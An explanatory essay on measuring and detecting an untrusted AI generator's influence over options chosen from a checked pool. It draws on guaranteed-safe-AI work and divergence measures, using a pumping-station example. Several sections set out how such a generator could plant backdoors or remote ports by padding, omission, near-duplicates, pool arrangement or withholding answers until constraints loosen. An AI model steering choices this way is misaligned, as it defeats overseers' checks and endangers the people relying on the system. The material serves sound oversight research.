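# Measuring and detecting a candidate generator's influence on what gets chosen

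## Generators, checkers and the pool of options

A candidate generator is a system that proposes options for someone else to choose from. Examples include a recruitment agency that draws up a shortlist and an AI system that writes twenty versions of a program for an engineer to choose from. The chooser can only pick from the options on the list, so whoever composes the list can influence the result. This matters most when people distrust the generator and rely on checking its proposals for safety.

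Suppose a water company needs new control software for a pumping station. An AI system, the generator, writes designs. A checker, a separate program the company trusts, tests each design against a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. This specification requires that the pressure in the mains never exceed a limit and that the reservoir never run dry. The generator keeps writing designs until 100 have passed, and those 100 form the pool. The company then picks one at random, each with an equal chance, and installs it. The random draw is this company's selection rule, but another company might take the cheapest design from the same pool.

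The checker rejects designs that break the specification, and the draw prevents the generator from choosing the winning design. But some designs include a port that lets outsiders change the software remotely, and the specification doesn't mention ports. If the generator puts the port into all 100 designs, the station gets a port whichever design is drawn.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known formal version of the idea of relying on the checker rather than on the AI system. The paper argues that testers can find failures, but that finding none proves little. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, and users still got round its safeguards within a day. In place of tests, the paper proposes a quantitative guarantee with three components.

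The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state of the world and each action. The set can contain more than one distribution because some uncertainty is hard to express as a single number. The safety specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI system with a world model. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. For the pumping station, the world model would cover pumps, pipes and demand for water, and the verifier might prove that the chance of excess pressure stays below one in a million a year.

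Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check), and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They do not specify how the AI system should be built. If the verifier can establish that an output satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system that produced it. The design therefore permits an untrusted generator.

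The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, set out to build something of this kind. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help write the world model and the specification and would search for proofs, which a proof-checker would check. Demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids were meant to persuade researchers and governments that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was workable.

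That plan has since changed. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI systems for the workflow. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's funding. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved £18m into tools for modelling and proof, judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and made cybersecurity the first application.

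According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59m in funding, of which £22m goes to eight projects on whether AI can help to prove production-grade software and hardware secure. ARIA has dropped a planned second funding call on applying the work to physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity call is open until 31 October 2026 and offers £2.5m to £3.5m per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA is thus funding better checkers, while the gatekeeper that would stand between powerful AI and the world is still a proposal.

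### What the check leaves open

Formal checking has a respectable record. Ammann points to HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case, but only for the properties in the specification.

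A specification can be wrong, for example when it relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a vague notion such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how a proxy may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Unsafe options then pass the check.

A specification can also be incomplete without containing any errors. One of the paper's examples is translating old C code into Rust, a programming language with stronger protection against memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and be free of specified classes of security flaw, and the paper acknowledges that such specifications "can be partial". Two translations can both meet this specification and still differ in speed, in the outside libraries they depend on, or in a weakness outside the listed classes.

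Some of this freedom is deliberate. The paper says that a system should be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, to relieve optimisation pressure, because a system with an unbounded target always has a reason to push further. But many options can then meet the requirement equally well, and the specification gives no ground for preferring one. Only the highest of the paper's eight levels of specification, which would encode "all things that humans might want, in all contexts", would cover every difference that matters to people. Nobody has written such a specification, and the two clauses for the pumping station fall far short of it.

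In principle, the specification could also cover the generator's bias. The formal definition applies to whole policies, meaning rules that map what a system has observed to a distribution over its actions, so the specification could require that the distribution of proposals show no undue preference for ports. A verifier would then need access to the policy itself. A checker that receives finished designs one at a time has no access to that distribution, and each of the 100 designs with a port is acceptable on its own.

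Better proof tools move the difficulty but don't remove it. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must then audit. An auditor who thinks of ports can add a clause about them, but the generator can still vary any property that no auditor thought of.

### Three ways to bias a pool

If an honest generator would put the port into one design in eight, a pool of 100 would hold an average of 12.5 such designs, and the draw would pick one of them with a probability of 12.5 per cent. A biased generator can raise that probability by adding favoured options, leaving out competing ones, or filling the pool with near-duplicates.

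The generator might add favoured options by writing 80 designs honestly, ten of them with the port, and then writing 20 more that all have it. The port would then be in 30 of the 100 designs.

Leaving options out takes more work but is harder to detect. The generator writes 800 designs honestly, about 100 of which have the port, then submits those and deletes the other 700. The chosen design is now certain to have the port. An honest generator might have written any of the submitted designs, so the only evidence of bias is the absence of the deleted ones, which nobody outside ever saw.

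A generator can use near-duplicates to exploit a draw that counts entries rather than distinct designs. For example, it writes 40 different designs, five of them with the port, which is the proportion an honest generator would produce. It then fills the remaining 60 places with trivial variants of those five, made by renaming a variable or swapping two independent steps. Each variant is formally a separate program and passes the check on its own. The pool still contains only 40 distinct designs, but 65 of its 100 entries have the port.

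Whether a generator biases the pool by adding near-duplicates or by leaving options out makes no difference to a single uniform draw, because only the share of entries with a port counts. The method does greatly affect how the bias can be detected. An inspector can find near-duplicates by comparing the pool's entries with one another, but can notice omissions only with some idea of what the pool should have contained.

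### The reference distribution and the target set

A probability distribution lists every possible outcome of a process with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A reference generator is a source of options whose distribution represents unbiased proposals, such as an older AI model that the water company trusts or a team of engineers. The target set is the group of options that a biased generator makes more likely to be chosen. The overseer, here the water company, usually does not know which options those are.

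| Symbol | Meaning | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| S | all options that pass the checker | every design that respects the pressure and reservoir limits |
| Q | the reference distribution over S | how often an honest generator would produce each of those designs |
| n | the pool size | 100 |
| T | the target set, a part of S | the designs with a remote port |
| t = Q(T) | the probability that Q gives to the target set | 1/8 |

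Q describes the reference generator's output after the check because the checker also changes the proportions. Suppose the reference generator writes 1,000 designs, and 100 of them have the port. If 80 of those pass, along with 560 of the other 900, then t is 80 out of 640, or one in eight, although only one in ten designs had the port before the check. The checker caused this increase, so attributing it to the generator would be a mistake.

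### Bits

The generator's influence is measured in bits, where each bit is one doubling of probability. When t is one in eight, a pool with 25 port designs doubles the chance, which is one bit. A pool with 50 corresponds to two bits and a pool with 100 to three, the maximum here because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a target that an honest generator would hit once in 1,024 times, the maximum is ten bits.

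How much harm a single bit can do depends on how likely a dangerous answer was to begin with. *How to safely use an optimizer*, an online essay about getting useful work from an untrusted AI, assumes that dangerous answers are a tiny fraction of those that pass the check, because a plan has to be highly optimised to do serious damage. On that assumption, one bit raises a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer to two in a million.

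The commenter Gwern objected that insecurity is the normal state of computer systems. In his example, an AI planning a cure for cancer has to choose between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. Suppose MongoDB is more likely to be left open to intruders through a default password, and the AI would benefit if its files leaked. It can favour MongoDB every time, or delete the candidate plans that contain PostgreSQL. Reviewers then see plans that agree with one another and give truthful reasons. If honest planners would split evenly between the two, the AI needs one bit of influence to make the less secure database certain.

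Another commenter replied that this would take far more than the one bit the essay's method allows. That method, one of several that cap a generator's influence, confines the AI to a small random subset of the passing answers. If two answers survive, the AI may choose between them, which gives it much less freedom than settling any detail it likes. If half the passing plans use MongoDB, for example, a choice between two random plans lets the AI raise the probability of MongoDB from 50 to 75 per cent. It would need seven surviving plans to get past 99. Gwern was counting the rise in the probability of an outcome, while his critic was counting the answers on offer. The essay's author agreed with the critic and added that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it looks. Selection power, the measure of a generator's influence, counts the rise in probability, as Gwern did.

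Bits therefore measure the generator's influence, not the danger of the chosen plan. In an earlier version of Gwern's story, every plan uses MongoDB and none mentions setting a password, because nobody asked for one. If honest planners would have forgotten it too, t is close to 1 and the AI has exerted almost no influence, but the data still leak. The essay's author regarded this as an ordinary security fault, easier to guard against than a capable adversary. That seems fair, but no measure of the generator's bias will detect the fault.

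### Measuring and detecting

If the overseer knows the reference distribution, the target set and the make-up of the pool, it can calculate the generator's influence by comparing the target's chance in the draw with t. Detecting influence is a different task, because the water company has only the 100 designs and perhaps some samples from a reference generator. The number of port designs also varies by chance. Roughly three honest pools in four would contain between 9 and 16, so a pool with 16 is no evidence of bias, but an honest generator would almost never produce one with 50. The company can make this comparison only if it already suspects ports. If it doesn't know the target set, it has to look for any kind of difference among designs that vary in thousands of respects, some of which will look unusual even in an honest pool.

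## Expressing influence over an outcome in bits

The port at the pumping station was easy to measure because the example had a known target and reference rate. The usual starting point for the general case is a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in the online essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He wanted a number for how strongly a mind or any other process pushes events towards the outcomes it prefers.

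Optimisation power in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, in order of preference, as the outcome the process achieved. Suppose the water company can install any of eight designs and picks the one that the generator ranks second. Two of the eight designs rank at least that high, so the optimisation power is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The design the generator ranks first would have scored 3 bits, and the one it ranks last would have scored 0.

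The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that matching a Shakespeare play by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries. The score also measures how surprised an observer would be to see such a good result if nothing had been steering events.

Commenters on the essay objected that the formula leaves out the number of attempts a process needs. Yudkowsky regarded effort as a separate question, which seems right for an overseer. A generator that writes 800 honest designs and deletes 700 does more work than one that puts the port into every design from the start, but the station gets a port in both cases.

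### The baseline

The calculation needs two inputs: a preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes. The simplest measure is a count, but the score then depends on what one counts. If only one of the eight designs has a port, getting the port scores 3 bits. Suppose that design can be written as nine different programs, and each of the others as only one. If one counts programs instead of designs, 9 of the 16 have the port, and the same outcome scores 0.83 bits.

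Padding the list causes a similar problem. If eight absurd designs are added and the generator ranks them all last, its second choice goes from second out of eight to second out of sixteen. The score rises from 2 bits to 3, although nothing has changed at the station.

A default distribution, which gives each outcome the probability it would have had without any steering, solves the padding problem. The score becomes the negative logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome. The absurd designs get almost no probability, so they barely affect the score. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for a default distribution, and the plain count is the special case in which all outcomes are equally likely.

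*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), an essay from a research camp on AI safety, suggests deriving the default distribution from how often a reference agent would reach each state in the same environment. It is generally unclear how to remove an optimiser from the world while leaving everything else unchanged. This is easier with a candidate generator, because the company can swap in another generator and keep the same checker and the same draw. The chosen design then follows the reference distribution Q, but finding a suitable reference generator is a separate practical problem.

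### Unknown preferences

The other input, the preference ordering, is more problematic. Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string and asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly that string. An observer who chooses the ordering after seeing the result can always rank that result first. Every string would then score 30 bits, and every design the company installs would likewise show the maximum influence.

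His answer is that a claim about someone's preferences should shorten the description of what happened by more bits than the claim takes to state. Naming one particular string of 30 coin flips as the goal takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits saved by predicting it. "All heads" takes only a few bits to state, so 30 heads in a row would support the claim that something wanted heads.

At the pumping station, "the generator favours ports" is a short claim, and finding a port in all 100 designs in the pool would justify it. But a generator might favour a weakness that takes pages of code to describe. An overseer would then need a lot of evidence to identify the preference before it could measure how strongly the generator had acted on it.

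A high score is also not necessarily strong evidence of steering. One commenter on the essay imagines an observer who knows that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. For that observer, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

### Gambles and utilities

Even a known ordering is not enough when chance plays a part, as it does whenever the company draws from a pool. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state, with equal probability, to one that reaches the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent reaches the second-best state more than half the time, we can't tell from the ordering which agent does better, because it doesn't include how far apart the states are.

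Averaging the bits can score a gamble above a certain outcome that the generator much prefers. With eight equally likely designs, an even chance of the best (3 bits) or the worst (0 bits) averages 1.5 bits, while the third-best design for certain scores 1.4. But a generator that values the third-best design almost as much as the best would much prefer the certain outcome.

Other variants therefore use utilities, numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. One replaces the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved with the share of default expected utility that such outcomes contribute. If three equally likely designs are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the generator, the best contributes 4/7 of the expected utility. Achieving it therefore scores 0.81 bits, compared with 1.58 bits by rank alone.

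Utilities have no natural zero, so this variant measures them from the worst outcome on the list. Adding a design worth minus one million, which nobody would ever write, lowers the best design's share to almost exactly one third and raises its score back to 1.58 bits. An outcome with no chance of happening can therefore remove the information that the utilities were supposed to add.

John Wentworth's construction avoids the worst outcome by turning utilities into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles the probability. Raising expected utility then amounts to shortening the average description of the results in a code built for that distribution. This gives a measure in bits, but multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the gain in bits by ten, even though the preferences are the same.

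Such rescaling does not affect Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which defines the score as the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have produced at least as much expected utility. A generator gets no credit for disruption that doesn't advance its aims. The drawback is that a gamble's score no longer equals the average score of its outcomes.

It is hard to design a score without giving up some useful property. Suppose a score averages over gambles, always rises with expected utility, and is zero when expected utility stays the same. Because it averages, it must be the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. Ranking gambles by that expected value gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, so the number must be the utility itself, up to a choice of zero and unit. The score would then give an observer no information beyond expected utility.

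A more basic problem for an overseer is that the utility-based variants require more information about the generator's preferences than Yudkowsky's original measure, and the water company doesn't even have the preference ranking that the original needs.

### The worst case over all target sets

A target set expresses a much simpler preference, since an option is either in T or outside it. If the chosen option is in T, Yudkowsky's score with Q as the baseline is log₂(1/Q(T)), which is 3 bits for the port. To cover a generator that succeeds only some of the time, let P be the probability distribution of the option that the company ends up with. The generator's selection power for T is then

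log₂ (P(T) / Q(T)).

For an honest generator, P(T) equals Q(T), so the selection power is zero, as it should be. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits would give 3/8 of a bit even without any influence, because one honest choice in eight has a port and scores 3 bits.

P has to cover all the pools that a generator might submit. An honest pool that happens to contain 16 port designs gives the port a 16 per cent chance in that draw, which is 0.36 bits above the reference level. Other honest pools contain 12 or fewer, and the average chance over all honest pools is the reference level of 12.5 per cent.

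If the company doesn't know T, it can still ask how much any target set could have gained. The mathematics is standard. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a review of ways to compare probability distributions, proves the general theorem but does not discuss generators. The application to generators, here and below, is derived from the definitions above, and the figures for the pumping station are invented.

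For a finite set of options the proof is short. For each option x, take the ratio P(x)/Q(x), and let M be the largest of these ratios. Then P(x) is at most M × Q(x) for every option. Adding this up over all the options in T gives P(T) ≤ M × Q(T), whichever set T is, so no target set can gain more than log₂ M bits. The set that contains only the option with the largest ratio gains exactly that much. Therefore

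max over T of log₂ (P(T)/Q(T)) = max over x of log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) = D∞(P‖Q).

D∞(P‖Q) is the max-divergence of P from Q. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the same equality for infinite sets, using the least upper bound of the ratios because a largest ratio may not exist. Their results are in nats because they use natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

With this result, the company doesn't need to guess the generator's preferences. If it can show that the max-divergence is at most 2 bits, it knows that no target has become more than four times as likely, including targets nobody at the company has thought of.

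Because the max-divergence covers every target, it also picks up harmless differences. If a generator proposes a clever pumping schedule that the reference generator would never produce, Q gives that design a probability of zero and the max-divergence is infinite. Or suppose that Q spreads its probability evenly over a million designs, and a generator always submits the same 100 of them. Each of the 100 goes from one chance in a million to one in a hundred, a rise of 13.3 bits, even if the usual share of them have ports and they were originally picked at random. The max-divergence is the most that a generator could have gained by aiming at any target, so a high value doesn't prove that it was aiming at one.

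An overseer can get a more useful figure by sorting the designs into groups, such as those with a port and those without, and comparing the groups' probabilities. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that grouping never increases the divergence, so the grouped figure is a lower bound on the full one. It can be far below the full figure, because a generator may change the probabilities of designs within a group without changing the group's total. Still, exact probabilities for individual designs are rarely available. Yudkowsky likewise expected that nobody could calculate his own measure exactly for most real problems, so he offered it as a standard to think with.

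### Averages and additive gains

There are other common ways to compare two distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the same log-ratios as the max-divergence but averages them, giving each option a weight equal to its probability under P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Total variation distance is the largest value of P(T) − Q(T) over all target sets T. It measures the increase in a target set's probability in percentage points, whereas max-divergence measures the factor by which that probability is multiplied.

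A small example shows the differences. Each design has no port, a password-protected port or a port open to anyone. The first three rows give the number of choices of each kind per 1,024. Generator A replaces some protected ports with open ones, while generator B doubles the number of both kinds of port.

| | Reference | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No port | 896 | 896 | 768 |
| Protected port | 127 | 112 | 254 |
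| Open port | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Max-divergence | – | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | – | 0.043 bits | 0.083 bits |
| Total variation distance | – | 1.5 points | 12.5 points |

Generator A makes an open port sixteen times as likely, which is 4 bits. But open ports account for only 1 choice in 64, so they add just 4/64, or 0.063 bits, to the Kullback-Leibler average. The protected ports, which have become slightly rarer, subtract 0.020 bits. Generator B therefore looks more biased than generator A by both Kullback-Leibler divergence and total variation distance, even though generator A is the more biased one if the company is worried about open ports. Comparing only the total number of ports would miss generator A's bias, since it produces 128 per 1,024, just as the reference generator does.

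The Kullback-Leibler divergence is also the average number of bits of evidence that one observed choice gives for P over Q. Someone who knew both distributions exactly would need about 230 choices by generator A to collect ten bits of evidence against it, and about 120 by generator B. Generator A is therefore harder to detect, even though it has the larger effect on the dangerous designs.

Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence never exceeds the max-divergence, and that when both are finite, they are equal only if P is Q restricted to some set of outcomes. For the generator that wrote honest designs and deleted every one without a port, the chosen design follows Q restricted to port designs, and both measures give log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Any generator that guarantees a port must score at least 3 bits on both measures, because the probabilities of "port" and "no port"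 alone already differ from those under Q by that much. Deleting the unwanted designs therefore makes a port certain with the smallest possible departure from Q, and in that sense is the least conspicuous way to do it.

Total variation distance is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. A limit of one percentage point would let a one-in-a-million flaw become a one-in-a-hundred flaw, a rise of more than 13 bits. For common outcomes, total variation distance is stricter than max-divergence. A 1-bit limit on max-divergence lets a generator turn an even chance into a certainty, a gain of 50 percentage points. In general, a max-divergence of b bits allows a gain in probability of at most 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, because Q(T) must be at least P(T)/2ᵇ.

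A small Kullback-Leibler divergence also limits the additive gain. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. (van Erven and Harremoës state the inequality for a distance twice as large as the one used here.) For generator A, the limit is about 12 points. The max-divergence has no similar limit and can be very large even when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is close to zero.

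### Successive stages

Suppose the AI system also proposes suppliers for the station's sensors, and an honest generator would lead the company to a certain supplier one time in four. Making that supplier certain takes 2 bits, on top of the 3 bits for the port. If the choices are independent, an honest generator would produce both results together one time in 32, so making both certain takes 5 bits. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that max-divergences add up in this way over any number of independent choices. Kullback-Leibler divergences also add up. Total variation distances do not, because the port's probability rises by 87.5 percentage points and the supplier's by 75, which sum to 162.5, and no probability can rise by more than 100.

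In practice a generator often sees the result of one choice before it makes its next proposals. The sum then still works as an upper limit. Write x for the first choice and y for the second. The ratio for the pair is

P(x, y)/Q(x, y) = P(x)/Q(x) × P(y | x)/Q(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability of y once x has happened. If the first factor never exceeds 2ᵇ and the second never exceeds 2ᶜ, whatever the first choice was, then the product never exceeds 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, and the max-divergence of the whole sequence is at most b + c bits. The actual figure may be lower, because the first choice that gained most may leave the generator little room in the second.

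Limiting influence over each choice therefore only weakly limits influence over a long project. If an AI system proposes options for twenty modules of the control software and has 1 bit of influence over each, its total influence can reach 20 bits. With that much influence, it could guarantee a combination of twenty details that honest generators would produce about once in a million projects.

Differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that limits what anyone can learn about a single person, uses the same accounting. Its privacy parameter limits the max-divergence between the results with and without that person's data. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the overall limit to a money budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part more makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. An overseer could budget influence similarly,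 for example by allowing 3 bits on the layout of the operators' screens and a tenth of a bit on anything that involves the network.

For long series of small steps, differential privacy has a tighter rule, advanced composition, which allows a small additive error in probability. For 10,000 choices with 0.01 bits of influence each, the plain sum is 100 bits, while the tighter rule gives about 6 bits if the overseer accepts an additive error of one in a million. Applying the rule to generators also requires that no choice make any option much less likely than the reference generator would, so the overseer has to limit omissions as well as additions. The additive error matters when the target is very rare. A flaw with a reference probability of one in a billion could become a thousand times as likely, a rise of 10 bits, and still be within the rule.

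## How the contents of the pool shape the final choice

Selection power depends on P(T), the chance that the company ends up with an option from the target set. That chance follows from what the generator puts into the pool and from the selection rule.

Suppose the target is a backdoor, a hidden command that shuts down the pumps, and an honest generator would include it in one passing design in a million. The pool again holds 100 designs. A generator that fills the pool with backdoored designs makes the backdoor certain under any selection rule, a gain of log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. But other generators may supply most of the pool, or a pool full of backdoors may be too easy to spot. The selection rule determines how much influence the generator can get from planting only one or two backdoored designs.

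### Random choice

Let K be the number of designs in the pool that belong to the target set. A uniform draw gives each design a chance of 1/n, so a target design wins with probability K/n. K can vary from pool to pool, and averaging over all the pools that the generator might submit gives

P(T) = E[K]/n,

where E[K] is the expected number of target designs. For an honest generator E[K] is n × t, so P(T) equals t.

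If the generator plants one backdoored design and writes the other 99 honestly, the chance that the final choice is backdoored rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred. That is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Backdooring the other 99 designs as well adds only 6.6 bits, because each further bit requires twice as many backdoored designs.

One planted design has such a large effect only because the target is rare. By contrast, one in eight honest designs has a remote port, so planting another raises the expected number in the pool from 12.5 to about 13.4, an increase of a tenth of a bit.

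A larger pool weakens the effect of a single planted design. In a pool of 10,000, one planted design would give the backdoor about 6.7 bits instead of 13.3. But enlarging the pool doesn't help if the generator plants a fixed share of it, because filling 1% of the places gives the backdoor 13.3 bits in a pool of any size.

For a single draw, only the expected number of backdoors matters, so a generator has the same selection power whether it plants one backdoor in every pool or fills every hundredth pool with them. The two strategies differ if the company takes two different designs from the same pool for two stations, because a pool full of backdoors would compromise both stations, while a single backdoor could compromise at most one.

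### Highest-score choice

Now suppose the company takes the cheapest design in the pool. If one backdoored design is cheaper than the other 99, the company will choose it, so that single design gives the generator the full 19.9 bits of influence. If the company chose at random instead, the generator's influence would be 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) lower.

The figure of 19.9 bits depends on the reference level, which is now the chance that the cheapest design in an honest pool has the backdoor. If the backdoor doesn't affect a design's cost, every honest design is equally likely to be the cheapest, and the reference level is still one in a million. But if the backdoor made a design cheaper than any design without one, the company would install a backdoor whenever an honest pool contained one, which would happen about once in 10,000 pools. The generator could then add only 13.3 bits, and the company's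 preference for cheap designs would account for the other 6.6.

Beating 99 honest designs is also hard. A design that is cheaper than 95 per cent of honest designs beats all 99 with a probability of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6 per cent, which is worse than its 1 per cent chance in a random draw. A design that is cheaper than 99 per cent of them wins 37 per cent of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring design therefore gives some protection against a generator that is merely good at its task, but very little against one that is much better than the other generators. A generator that writes the whole pool doesn't need to be good at the task, because it can make the other 99 designs expensive.

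*Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules in recommender systems. Large platforms often use a fast program to pick a short list of candidates for each user and a slower one to rank them. The paper's example has ten users, ten items and lists of four. One item appears on all ten lists but usually ranks last. If each user looks only at the top item, ranking gives every item one view, while shuffling the lists gives the over-listed item an average of 2.5. If that item appeared on only four lists, its fair share, it would average one view under shuffling too. The extra places therefore multiply its views by 2.5, or 1.3 bits, under random choice and make no difference under ranking.

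Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 1,000 items, ten of which had low scores but a high chance of getting onto the lists. Random ordering gave more than a fifth of all views to the top 1 per cent of items, the most unequal result of any method they compared on these data. Ranking spread views more evenly because the items that were listed too often scored poorly. It may not help against a generator that can predict the company will take the cheapest design, since such a generator would plant a cheap one.

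### Threshold choice

A company can also set a quality threshold and draw at random from the designs that reach it. If the planted design and H honest ones reach the threshold, the planted design's chance of being chosen is 1/(1 + H). This chance ranges from 1/100 when all 99 honest designs reach the threshold, the same as in a random draw from the whole pool, to 1 when none of them does.

H varies by chance. If each honest design reaches the threshold with probability h, averaging over the possible values of H gives the planted design a chance of

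(1 − (1 − h)ⁿ) / (n × h).

The table applies this formula to a pool of 100 with one planted design that always reaches the threshold. It assumes that the company orders a new pool if no design reaches the threshold, and that honest designs reach it equally often with or without the backdoor.

| Share of honest designs that reach the threshold | Average number of honest rivals | Chance of the planted design | Selection power |
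|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 1% | 13.3 bits |
| 50% | 49.5 | 2% | 14.3 bits |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10% | 16.6 bits |
| 1% | 1.0 | 63% | 19.3 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 95% | 19.9 bits |

Each time the company halves the share of honest designs that qualify, the generator gains about one bit of influence over the choice, until only a few honest designs are left. A stricter threshold gets the company a better design but also makes a planted design more likely to win, if the generator can produce one that meets the threshold.

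A generator that supplies the whole pool may also be able to influence the threshold. If none of its designs qualifies, the company may decide it has asked for too much and lower the threshold. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a similar danger for its own method, in which an untrusted AI withholds an answer until the overseer has relaxed the constraint enough to admit a dangerous one. It suggests comparing several AI systems, but notes that this would fail if all the sufficiently capable ones withheld answers to the same problems.

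### Leaving options out

The generator that deleted every design without a port gained three bits by omission alone. More generally, suppose a generator submits only those of its honest designs that fall in a set A, which has reference probability a. Each design in A becomes 1/a times as likely as before, so under random choice a target set entirely inside A gains log₂(1/a) bits. Leaving out half of the honest output adds one bit, and leaving out three quarters adds two.

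A target that lies only partly inside A gains less. If ports are equally common in designs with and without diesel pumps, leaving out all the diesel designs does not make a port more likely to be chosen. Large gains also require a lot of private searching. To make the one-in-a-million backdoor certain by omission alone, the generator would have to write about 100 million designs and submit only the 100 or so that contain it.

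Omission requires far fewer replacements when the company chooses the highest-scoring design than when it draws at random. Suppose a pool of 100 honest designs, 12 of which have a port, is listed from cheapest to most expensive. The 12 port designs divide the other 88 into 13 groups with the same average size, so an average of 88/13, or about seven, designs come before the first port design. If the generator replaces those seven with more expensive honest designs that have no port, the company is certain to get a port, a gain of three bits over the reference level of one in eight. The same replacement would not change the odds in a random draw, because the pool would still contain 12 port designs.

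In the extreme case, the generator offers only one option, which the company can accept or reject. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this situation for public budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters choose between it and a fallback that the law sets in advance. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further helps the official win a larger budget, because voters will accept a lot of overspending to avoid having almost no service.

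Oregon's school districts provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the proposed levy often had a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets. School budgets are very different from hidden flaws in software, but the water company also has a fallback if its old control software still works, so it can reject a pool it doesn't like.

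### Correlations within a pool

Which designs appear together in a pool can matter a great deal when the highest-scoring design is chosen, but not when the choice is random. Suppose the company orders eight pools of 100 designs for eight stations. The generator writes 800 designs honestly, 100 of them with a port, and submits them all unaltered. It controls only which pool each design goes into.

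If the company draws at random, the generator gains nothing by changing how it arranges the port designs across pools. The average pool still contains 12.5 of them, so on average one station in eight gets a port.

If the company takes the cheapest design from each pool, the generator can put the 100 cheapest designs without a port into one pool and one of the seven cheapest port designs into each of the other seven. These port designs nearly always win, because the cheapest designs without a port are all in the eighth pool. Seven of the eight stations get a port, compared with an average of one for an honest generator. This raises a station's average chance of getting a port from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent, an increase of 2.8 bits.

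Together, the 800 designs are exactly what an honest generator would have written, so the company could undo this bias by shuffling all 800 before dividing them into pools. Threshold choice has the same weakness, because a port design's chance of being chosen depends on how many designs in its pool qualify.

### Distinct options and near-duplicates

The company could require all 100 designs to be different. If only m target designs pass the checker, they can fill at most m of the n places, so a random choice picks a target design with probability at most m/n. Suppose five million designs pass the checker, five of them have the backdoor, and an honest generator is equally likely to write any of the five million. The reference level is one in a million, as before, but the chance of choosing a backdoored design can't exceed 5 per cent. The generator can gain at most 15.6 bits instead of 19.9,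 or 9.0 bits in a pool of 10,000 different designs. Under highest-score choice, the requirement helps very little, because one backdoored design is enough if it scores best.

This limit also disappears if the generator can fill the pool with trivial variants of one backdoored design. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study the same problem in social media feeds, where a campaign may post many versions of one claim. If a feed picks posts uniformly, a campaign that adds 900 variants to 100 existing posts gets 90 per cent of the views. They argue that merging posts above a similarity threshold is not a reliable remedy, because generative AI can produce variants at every degree of similarity.

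They propose giving similar items less weight instead. Their simplest method links any two items closer than a certain radius and groups items that have exactly the same neighbours. Each group gets an equal share of the total weight, which its members divide equally. The final weights are an average over all radii up to a chosen limit. A near-copy then mostly takes weight from the item it copies and from that item's neighbours. Berriaud and colleagues prove an upper limit on a campaign's total weight that depends on how much its variants differ from the original but not on how many there are.

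In the pumping-station pool, which has 40 different designs and 60 trivial variants of the five that had a port, these weights would reduce the chance of choosing a design with a port from 65 per cent to about 12.5 per cent, as long as the 40 designs are far enough apart.

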